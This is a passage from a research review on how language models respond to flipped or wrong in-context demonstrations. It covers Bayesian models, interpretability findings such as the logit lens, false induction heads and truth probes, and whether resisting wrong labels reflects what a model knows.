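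They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the processes. A small amount of fine-tuning strongly changed the priors over tasks but not the models' knowledge of each task, so examples in the prompt could still get a model to perform a neglected task. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before these examples stopped working. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, affected task knowledge more, including knowledge of the task it was meant to favour.

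The first result may explain the effects of instruction tuning. If light training mostly moves priors, it could make a model much more resistant to flipped labels without teaching it anything about reviews. But the finding comes from toy models and from training on a single task, so it is only suggestive for a model like Flan-PaLM, whose instruction tuning was much broader.

The law's good fit is only limited evidence that models learn in a Bayesian way, because three formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fit about as well. On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the law's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for the other formulas. The law did predict better on the toy data. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicted the rest, the law had the smallest error, at 0.049, and the next best formula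 had 0.062. They conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they do not claim to have proved that models learn this way.

### When wrong examples help at first

Both formulas assume that more flipped demonstrations always favour the flipped rule, but true answers can become more common at first. Lin and Lee (2024) explain why in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. Their two modes, task retrieval and task learning, closely match Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one.

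Lin and Lee derive the two modes from a single Bayesian model. They assume the training data consists of groups of similar tasks, each a linear function with some noise, and work out how an ideal predictor would respond to a prompt. The demonstrations change the predictor's beliefs by raising the weight of the groups that fit best and by moving the centre of every group towards the function in the prompt. With few examples and tightly clustered groups, the reweighting has the larger effect, and the predictor uses the nearest familiar task. With many examples, the centres move far enough that it fits the demonstrations, whatever they are.

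When the labels are wrong but resemble a familiar task, the first few examples should therefore improve the answers, and later ones should make them worse. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with sums that were wrong in a consistent way. The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule, calculated from their error rates.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
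| Ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| The rule in the examples | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

Adding one example with a wrong sum to the prompt more than doubled the number of correct answers, presumably because it made clear that the task was some kind of addition. The share of correct answers peaked at two examples, and answers that followed the wrong rule began to outnumber correct ones somewhere between four and eight.

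Biased sums still gained on ordinary ones throughout. Ordinary sums outnumbered biased ones by about 38 to 1 after one example and 16 to 1 after two, but after sixteen the biased ones led by more than 5 to 1. The share of answers that fitted neither rule fell from 75% with no examples to about 35% after one. A formula with only two rules leaves those answers out, so a prior estimated from a prompt with no examples can be badly wrong if the prompt doesn't make the task clear.

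The same thing may have happened when flipped demonstrations raised Llama's accuracy on duplicate questions in Krishna Kumar's tests. If the model was still mostly retrieving the task, more flipped examples would eventually bring its accuracy back down.

Random labels should show the same rise and fall. Min and colleagues found that these labels reduced performance only slightly, but Lin and Lee note that those experiments used no more than 32 examples. Lin and Lee repeated the comparison with longer prompts, on models including Mistral 7B and Llama 2. The error rate started to rise after far fewer examples with random labels than with true labels.

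### How far real models depart from Bayesian updating

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found direct evidence that language models are not strict Bayesian learners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, they tested one requirement of Bayesian learning, called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 coin tosses and gives a probability of heads for the next one. It then makes up 25 more tosses, one at a time, and adds them to the prompt. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the model's prediction should stay the same on average over many repetitions.

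Most of the models passed the test with 25 invented tosses, though GPT-4 mostly did not. They failed more often with 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed a simple medical task in words. Falck and colleagues also found that as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 saw more tosses, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

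None of these tests used flipped labels, but a related requirement applies to prompts that do. A Bayesian learner should ignore the order of the examples if that order carries no information. But the models that Kossen and colleagues tested favoured whichever rule came later in the prompt. The crossover point can therefore depend on how a researcher arranges the examples, and a single arrangement could give a misleading number. Bigelow and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over 100 random sequences, but the resulting *b* and γ describe the average, and individual prompts may behave quite differently.

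Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the size of the departure matters more. They measured how many more bits are needed to encode a sequence using a model's predictions than using an ideal Bayesian's. After 256 random binary symbols, the difference was about 0.02 bits per symbol for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for the 14B version. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency of each symbol, especially when the models had seen few symbols.

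So a Bayesian formula can approximate a model's average predictions well even if the model does not carry out Bayesian inference. However, these tests use coin tosses and digits, which have no ordinary meaning that contradicts the examples. Models may depart further from the formula when the examples conflict with something learned in training.

Models may also weigh some kinds of evidence unequally. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found that models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the task did not present the model as having made a choice, so it may not affect flipped-label prompts, where the model only reads labels that others assigned.

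### The same belief can need different amounts of evidence

Even a perfect estimate of *b* would describe the model's belief under only one kind of prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much the kind of prompt can matter. They distinguish the content of a belief, which is the prediction it produces now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a probability of 50%. After one more head, under the usual Bayesian assumptions, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

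The crossover point resembles a measure of weight, since it is the amount of contrary evidence needed to overturn an answer. Li and colleagues measured weight directly in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model information that pointed to some share of heads, π, added *m* new tosses with a different share, κ, and fitted the model's prediction afterwards as

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

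The slope *a* measures how much of the old belief is left, and *S* measures how much the *m* new tosses contributed. The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is then *w* = *ma*/*S*. For example, if 16 new tosses had half as much influence as the old belief, its weight would be 32 tosses.

For a Bayesian learner, a list of 64 tosses and a sentence giving the totals should both count as 64 tosses of evidence. Across the nine models, the list counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the sentence as between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers also told a model the coin's rate of heads and asked for its estimate using two wordings that should have had the same answer. Under one wording, no amount of evidence changed the estimate, while under the other the stated rate counted as 54 tosses. The weights came close to 64 only when a reasoning step first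 wrote out the counts, which put both the list and the sentence between 58 and 67.

Steering produced another mismatch. Li and colleagues could get the same answer with a steering vector as with a list of tosses, but in the two 8B models, 16 new tosses undid the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. This raises some doubt about Bigelow and colleagues' treatment of steering as a simple change in the prior, although the two studies used very different tasks.

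Li and colleagues argue that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and use the text in the prompt to work out again how much weight to give it. Labelling reviews is a different task from tossing coins, and a belief from training has no text in the prompt for the model to go back to. But if flipped labels work in a similar way, the crossover point will change with the form of the demonstrations and the wording of the question, even when the model's belief about the reviews stays the same.

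## What happens inside a model that is shown wrong labels?

Halawi and colleagues decoded the provisional answers of models that had seen wrong labels and found that, in some models, these answers were more accurate partway through the computation than at the end. They suspected that such a model represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong labels in its output, which the final answer alone could not reveal. Their results partly support this idea, but the early accuracy seems to depend on the ordinary meanings of the label words.

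### Layers, attention heads and the logit lens

A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. An attention head might carry the label "negative" from a demonstration to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

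The logit lens applies this final step early. If *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the hidden state after layer ℓ, the provisional probabilities are

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, the matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after each layer shows at which layer one becomes more probable than the other.

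The lens can mislead, because middle layers may store information in a different form from the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens systematically favoured some words over others in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other models, its top prediction in most layers was often the token the model had just read. Their tuned lens corrects for this by passing the hidden state through a transformation trained separately for each layer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even these readings are correlational. An answer that researchers can decode from a layer may have no influence on the output, so they also need to change or remove parts of the model and check whether the output changes.

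### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned, on 14 classification datasets. They used 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt (20 for GPT-2 XL).

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or wrong labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at the "critical layer", where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. From there on, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. This decline, called "overthinking", appeared in all eleven models.

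To test whether the late layers cause the decline, the researchers removed parts of three models by setting those parts' outputs to zero. "Late" means after layer 30 in GPT-2 XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Demonstration labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs |
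|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

The clearest result is from GPT-J, where removing the late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by 10.3 points, about 37% of the 28-point accuracy gap between wrong and correct labels. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy almost as much, while removing only the late MLPs had almost no effect. This makes sense if the late heads bring in the wrong labels from the demonstrations. But GPT-2 XL gained only 2.7 points, and GPT-NeoX gained less than one, which could easily be chance.

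Even in GPT-J, removing the late layers left most of the gap between its scores with correct and wrong labels. The model still scored 16 points lower with wrong labels, so those labels had already affected its answers by layer 16.

The rise and fall in accuracy also depends on the prompt format. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats for film reviews in SST-2. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell in ten formats but not in four others. In the remaining format, the model did badly even with correct labels.

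Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on three models for which the logit lens worked poorly. On a dataset with three classes, accuracy with wrong labels peaked at roughly 40% to 45% in an early layer, then fell to chance. The pattern is therefore not just an artifact of the logit lens, although the peak was only about ten points above chance.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

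Earlier research had identified induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes. When the test item is a positive review, such a head finds the labels of the positive reviews in the demonstrations and makes those labels more probable. If the labels are wrong, the head promotes a wrong answer, and the researchers call it a false induction head.

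They measured how closely a head fits this description with a prefix-matching score:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the head's attention that goes to the label of demonstration *i*, and *C* is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that gives 60% of its attention to labels from the test item's class and 20% to labels from the other two classes combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced set of labels scores zero.

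The researchers calculated the scores on a toy task in which the model sorts words such as "onions" and "hockey" into vegetables, sports and animals. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. They removed the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and tested it on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong labels shrank by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap.

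The five heads also promote the labels they attend to. On the toy task, they raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04.

This is good causal evidence that a few heads contribute to the errors, but the 38.9% figure measures their contribution imprecisely. It averages percentages from different datasets, and where the gap is small, a tiny change in accuracy is a large percentage of it. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, for example, even removing five random heads closed 23% of the gap.

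When the labels are correct, removing the heads reduces performance only slightly, because the heads and the semantic prior support the same answer and the prior is usually enough on its own.

### Labels without a meaning

Halawi and colleagues also replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2. Despite the wrong demonstrations, the early layers did better than chance with the ordinary words, but not with the letters.

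The early layers might distinguish good reviews from bad ones both with ordinary labels and with labels like "A". But nothing in training connects a good review with "A", and the logit lens only detects a preference between the label words. The early accuracy with ordinary labels therefore depends on the semantic prior, which can evidently still affect the middle layers after many wrong demonstrations. This doesn't show that the model has judged the demonstrations to be false.

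Accuracy still fell in the late layers when the labels were the letters "A" and "B". Either letter could stand for a good or a bad review, so a model that learns from the prompt that "A" means a bad review is following the demonstrations, even though the researchers score its answer as wrong. At least some of what they call overthinking may therefore be ordinary in-context learning.

Models can also settle on an answer late when they have no prior belief to override. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models could only guess at without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. When they made one demonstration follow a different rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, even though the correct demonstrations far outnumbered the wrong one.

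Trained classifiers could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a strong preference only in the late ones. In the last layer shown, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. When all the demonstrations agreed, the probabilities were 0.53 and zero. A change of answer in the late layers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is suppressing something it knows.

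### How demonstrations compete with word meaning

Gao and Gao separated the influence of the demonstrations (*R*) from that of word meaning (*P*). They also traced how the demonstrations take effect in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each demonstration's sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence. Upper-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, then find the labels with a matching class and copy them.

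Attention heads that read labels from the prompt work with both "foo" and "bar" and familiar words with swapped meanings, so false induction heads are probably ordinary label-reading heads in a prompt whose labels are wrong. The meanings of the words influence the model through a separate pathway.

The readers can only match classes that the model already distinguishes. Gao and Gao tested classes that a simple classifier could not read from the hidden state, such as the third letter of a word. The models never learned these classes, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Writing the class into the hidden state by hand raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. These results support the idea that a model needs to tell good reviews from bad ones to follow flipped labels reliably.

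Gao and Gao also compared four sizes of Qwen3 base models, using twelve demonstrations. The last column is the average log-odds of the flipped label.

| Model | *R* (demonstrations) | *P* (word meaning) | *R* − *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The demonstrations and the meanings of words both have more influence in larger models, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size. The largest model follows flipped labels most, even though word meaning influences it more than it influences the smaller models. Weaker priors therefore don't explain why larger models follow flipped labels more, at least in this family. All four sizes have the same kinds of attention heads, so the change comes from how strong the existing parts are.

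In these models, some of the influence of word meaning enters in the late layers, where it competes with the readers. This fits poorly with the idea that the correct answer forms in early layers and is lost in later ones. GPT-J may work differently, or the logit lens may miss part of the process.

### When every demonstration has the same label

Liu makes a stronger claim, that models compute the right answer and then discard it. The evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which models that had seen eight "cat" labels rarely chose "dog" for a description of a dog. Liu applied the logit lens to one of the six models, Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" was more probable than "cat" on nearly 100% of the items. By layer 14, the share had fallen to 0%.

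However, every test item in the lens analysis described a dog, so a layer that always favoured "dog" would score 100% even if it couldn't tell dogs from cats. Liu also ran the reverse experiment, using "dog" labels and descriptions of cats, but reported only the final answers of four other models, which were right 0% to 10% of the time. Without lens readings for cat descriptions, we can't tell whether the middle layers recognised the animal.

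In the control condition, where the demonstrations had a balanced mixture of labels, accuracy on the dog items was again close to 100% in the middle layers but ended at 49%. This adds to the doubt that the middle layers recognised every dog, because there were no misleading labels to make the model lose half of the right answers. A general lean towards "dog" that later layers remove would explain the result better, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens favours some words.

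Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for such a bias, because both use the same lens and the same target word. This argument reasonably defends the difference in the late layers, but not the results in the middle layers, where a bias towards "dog" would raise both conditions to 100%.

Liu has better evidence about where the demonstrations take effect. Liu used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. Attention outputs from three layers of Pythia-1B, recorded while it read balanced demonstrations, were inserted while it read the misleading ones. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% it has with balanced demonstrations. These three layers evidently carry much of the demonstrations' influence. But the inserted activations came from the prompt with balanced demonstrations, so the recovery doesn't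 show that the model already had the right answer under the misleading ones.

### Does this count against Bayesian accounts?

Liu also argues that these results conflict with explanations of in-context learning as Bayesian updating. One argument uses demonstrations labeled with a mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". These labels fit no sensible task, so Liu expects a Bayesian learner to treat them as uninformative and return to sensible answers. Instead, the probability of "dog" was below 0.2%, while the five nonsense words had a combined probability of 42% to 67%.

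But nonsense labels are evidence of which words the prompt uses as labels. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible frequency of nonsense labels as equally likely. If the first eight labels are all nonsense, it should expect another with a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. A learner that expects prompts to be consistent would be even more certain. A Bayesian learner could therefore also give "dog" a very low probability.

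Liu's broader claim that models choose only among the demonstrated labels is also too strong. In a version with four animals, none of the demonstrations had the label "dog". Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" average probabilities of 34.5% and 40.9%, respectively, when it was the right answer.

A Bayesian learner could compute the right answer and then discard it, contrary to Liu's other argument. Bayesian accounts describe a model's predictions, not the order in which its layers compute them. A model could start with its prior and add the evidence from the demonstrations in later layers. Its middle layers would then show the answer that the prior favours, so even if the lens readings were reliable, they would not rule out a Bayesian account.

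Order effects like those Kossen and colleagues found are a bigger problem for Bayesian accounts. In an extreme case that Liu reports, one correct demonstration at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start had no effect.

### Do representations of truth change with context?

The logit lens tracks a model's preference between label words. Some researchers instead look for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. If context can reverse that direction, then context may change more than the model's choice of words.

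In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models to support or refute a statement, then subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response. They measured how far the resulting vector rotated when they added a passage to the prompt. Passages that contradicted a model's knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

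But the reported angle between the vectors with and without the passage does not depend on which response is true, because swapping "true" and "false" reverses both vectors. The experiment therefore measures how context affects the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement is true.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's hidden states whether the answer was factual. The classifier worked well when the prompt contained only the question.

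They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, which comes close to a flipped-label prompt. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The classifier reversed too, rating false answers as more factual than true ones. The instruction alone had made the classifier much less reliable, and adding the two examples completed the reversal.

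Even so, the model may have kept track of the truth. In an ordinary prompt, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the classifier may have learned to detect expected answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that this can push a classifier below chance and recommends training it on both honest and deceptive contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that classifiers trained on ordinary kinds of truth did poorly when a prompt made false statements the expected ones, while a classifier trained on all the contexts did well.

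Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained their classifier with opposite-day prompts included, to find a direction that tracks the truth whether or not the model reverses its answers. But this direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, they replayed a script in which the model praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions but reversed on questions about chakras, where the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, though the right answers to questions about its consciousness are more open to dispute.

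The changes were easy to undo. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the classifier's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Asking the model to review its claims about chakras partly restored the original readings. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role, and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs probably haven't changed.

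The hidden states were measured after the model had read an answer, so the measurements could not test whether these representations cause the model's answers. The retrained classifier also hasn't been tried on plain flipped demonstrations, which don't give the model a role or tell it to answer falsely, so it is unclear whether they would reverse the classifier.

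## Does resistance show belief, or something else?

In Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day test, Gemma 3 27B got only 11.8% of basic factual questions right, but it evidently hadn't lost its knowledge of facts such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A model can therefore show almost no resistance and still have that knowledge. A model can also keep giving the true label for several reasons other than belief.

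### Other explanations of resistance

| Explanation | Why the model keeps giving the true label | Observation that would separate it from belief |
|---|---|---|
| It can't learn new rules from a prompt | It recognises the task and ignores which label goes with which input | It also fails to learn unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" |
| The label words pull towards their usual meaning | "Positive" is a hard word to attach to a hostile review | Resistance changes when the label words change and the items stay the same |
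| An instruction names the task | The instruction uses the labels in their ordinary sense and outweighs the examples | Resistance falls when the prompt contains only examples |
| It treats wrong labels as mistakes | It discounts them as errors by whoever wrote the prompt | Resistance falls when the prompt explains that the reversal is deliberate |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same prompt. Treating labels as mistakes is only a partial alternative to belief, because a model needs some information about the right label before it can discount a wrong one.

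### Models that can't learn a new rule

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately in 14 base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 16 classification datasets on sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, with a fresh set for every test item, in one of three conditions:

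- **Correct labels** in an ordinary prompt, where both abilities can help.
- **Random labels** in the same prompt, where only task recognition can help.
- **Abstract labels** (numbers, letters or symbols) in a prompt that doesn't name the task, where the model has to learn the mapping.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models and prompts grew. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points after eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations helped large models a lot but hardly helped small ones. After 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones.

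A small model could resist flipped labels simply because it recognises the task as sentiment analysis and can't learn anything else from the prompt. Its resistance would then be weak evidence of how firmly it holds any belief. But this can't explain every case, since text-curie-001 learned the labels "foo" and "bar" far better than it learned flipped labels.

An inability to learn new mappings may not explain davinci's resistance. Pan and colleagues' result suggests that the model could learn one, although it did badly with the labels "foo" and "bar" in tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues. The two studies used different datasets and labels, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

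Random labels are also an imperfect measure of task recognition. A model that learns from the pairs will pick up noise from the random labels, which lowers its score even if it recognises the task perfectly. This affects large models most, so the flat line may hide some improvement in recognition.

The balance between task recognition and task learning can also shift during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger. A model's resistance might therefore rise or fall between two stages of training without any change in what it has learned about reviews.

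### The pull of the label words

Models learn labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones, which suggests that the usual meanings of words interfere with learning. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Four models judged whether something was correct, but had to answer "No", "False" or "0" when it was. The table shows their scores under this convention, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

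| Model | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.838 |

Every model did best with "0". Llama was at chance with "No" and "False", but its score with "0" shows that it could make the judgement and express it under an unfamiliar convention. A researcher who had tried only the two words might have concluded that Llama couldn't tell correct from incorrect. The two Qwen models' scores fell much less with the words, so the strength of the pull varies between models. Even "0" may not be neutral, because it leans towards "negative".

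The label words also affected a classifier that read the models' internal states. It was trained on ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, and its accuracy dropped when "No" meant correct. The drop tended to be larger where the model followed the new convention more often (a rank correlation of 0.60). The classifier had probably learned in part to detect the word the model was about to produce, so reading a model's internal states doesn't automatically remove the influence of label words.

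### Instructions that outweigh the examples

All of Krishna Kumar's prompts named the task, so that experiment can't show how much of the resistance came from the instruction. An example in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even three words in a prompt can matter. Their method tests whether a model knows a fact by giving it a bare list of similar facts, such as scientists' names and birth years, with the last one unfinished. They call it "zero-prompt" because the model has to work out the question from the list.

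The table shows what Llama-2-7B gave as the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939.

| Examples before "Peter Grünberg" | Year given |
|---|---|
| Two correct years, with the words "was born in" | 1939 |
| Two wrong years, with the words "was born in" | 1939 |
| Four correct years, names and numbers only | 1939 |
| Four years, three of them wrong, names and numbers only | 2007 |

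When the prompt included "was born in", the model could identify the question without the examples, and wrong years did no harm. Without those words, wrong years made it unclear what the numbers meant. The model had presumably learned Grünberg's birth year before seeing either prompt, so the difference in resistance reflects the prompt. But this is only one illustration, and the two formats also use different numbers of examples.

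### Wrong labels as mistakes

Carelessness becomes a less plausible explanation for wrong labels as more of them appear in a prompt. If a careless writer gets one label in ten wrong, the chance of eight wrong labels in a row is one in 100 million. Even a writer who chose between two labels by tossing a coin would have only a one in 256 chance of getting all eight wrong. A model that reasoned well about mistakes should soon conclude that the labels were wrong on purpose.

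In some prompts, Kossen and colleagues told the models that the labels were flipped. These prompts offer a rough test of whether models resist because they take the labels for mistakes. The explanation helped LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B only when there were few demonstrations, and had a surprisingly weak effect on LLaMa-2-70B. It should have helped more if mistaken labels were the main reason these models resisted. But this is weak evidence, because base models may not make good use of an explanation.

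Prompts with only some wrong examples are a better place to look for this behaviour, since occasional mistakes are plausible there. Wu and colleagues tested one with Mistral-7B. They listed 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and recorded the probability that the model gave to each year. With a correct list, the probability settled at an average of about 0.85. They then replaced 40 of the entries in one of two ways:

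- **Unknown examples** had invented names and invented years. The model gave these years a probability close to zero, but its predictions for the real laureates around them hardly changed.
- **Incorrect examples** had real laureates with altered years. The model's probabilities for the correct years of nearby laureates fell sharply.

The model was vulnerable to errors that contradicted facts it had learned, such as a wrong birth year for Einstein, but robust when the examples gave birth years for invented people, which couldn't contradict anything it had learned. This contrast is good evidence of knowledge, although the experiment was not a flipped-label test, because only a fifth of the examples were wrong and the changes followed no fixed rule that the model could have learned. If resistance were a simple measure of knowledge, one would expect the model to be more robust where it had learned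 the answer.

The same study gives another reason to distinguish resistance from knowledge. Tested on 50 kinds of fact, chat-tuned models were almost always worse than their base versions at picking the right answer from 100 options. Yet instruction tuning made PaLM more resistant to flipped labels. The models and tuning differed between these two results, but the comparison suggests that resistance can rise without any gain in extractable knowledge.

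### Accurate reversal requires knowledge

Consider two invented models that label 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable, after flipped demonstrations. Model A resists and Model B follows the examples.

| | Accuracy against true labels | Good reviews called "positive" | Bad reviews called "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Model B | 10% | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 |

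Swapping all of Model B's answers would give 90% accuracy, so Model B must separate good reviews from bad ones as well as Model A does. Luck can't explain its low score, because the standard error for a guessing model on 1,000 reviews is only about 1.6 percentage points.

Information theory makes this exact. If the classes are balanced and the model is equally accurate on both, each answer carries

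$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the true class, where *a* is the accuracy. Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* changes nothing. Both models' answers carry about 0.53 bits per review, while a model at 50% carries none. Distance from 50%, in either direction, is what shows that a model can tell the classes apart.

Real models come close to this. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 22.5% accuracy after fully flipped demonstrations, so swapping its answers would give 77.5%. Swapping Gemma's opposite-day answers would give 88.2%. In both cases, reading low resistance as ignorance would lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

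The argument only works with balanced classes, because a model that gives every item the same label can score far from 50% on an unbalanced dataset. It also doesn't show where the ability came from. Kossen and colleagues' models learned from the prompt alone to tell two authors' private messages apart, so a model might also use the demonstrations to learn to separate good reviews from bad ones, and flipped labels teach that distinction just as well as correct ones.

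Flipped demonstrations can't supply the true answers, so resistance doesn't have this second problem. For reversal, the researcher has to show that the demonstrations couldn't have taught the model the distinction. The opposite-day prompt meets this requirement fairly well. Its two examples were the claims that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun, and neither could teach a model whether sound travels through a vacuum.

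### From telling classes apart to believing

A model can tell classes apart without believing much about them. It might sort reviews by words such as "trashy" and "charm", and accurately reverse its answers when the labels are flipped, without having any view about the films. Labels for sentiment or topic are also partly conventions, so a person can agree to call good reviews "negative" during a game without changing their mind about the films.

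The word "belief" fits better when the labels are "true" and "false" and the items are factual claims. A model that reliably calls true claims "false" and false claims "true" must have some information about which claims are true. But it could be sorting them by a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence sounds, or by what some imagined speaker would accept. Testing the model on popular misconceptions and surprising truths would help separate these possibilities.

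Changing the labels to "true" and "false" doesn't remove the problem of convention either, because a model can start using "false" as its word for true claims. Prompts that give wrong birth years avoid this problem, because they can't give a number a second meaning.

The opposite-day test is the closest to a flipped-label test on factual claims, although it uses an instruction as well as examples. Lampinen and colleagues report accuracy for three sets of questions, which allows a rough check of whether reversal correlates with knowledge. In the last column, *f* is again the distance moved towards full reversal.

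| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Opposite day | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 0.89 |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 0.79 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 0.56 |

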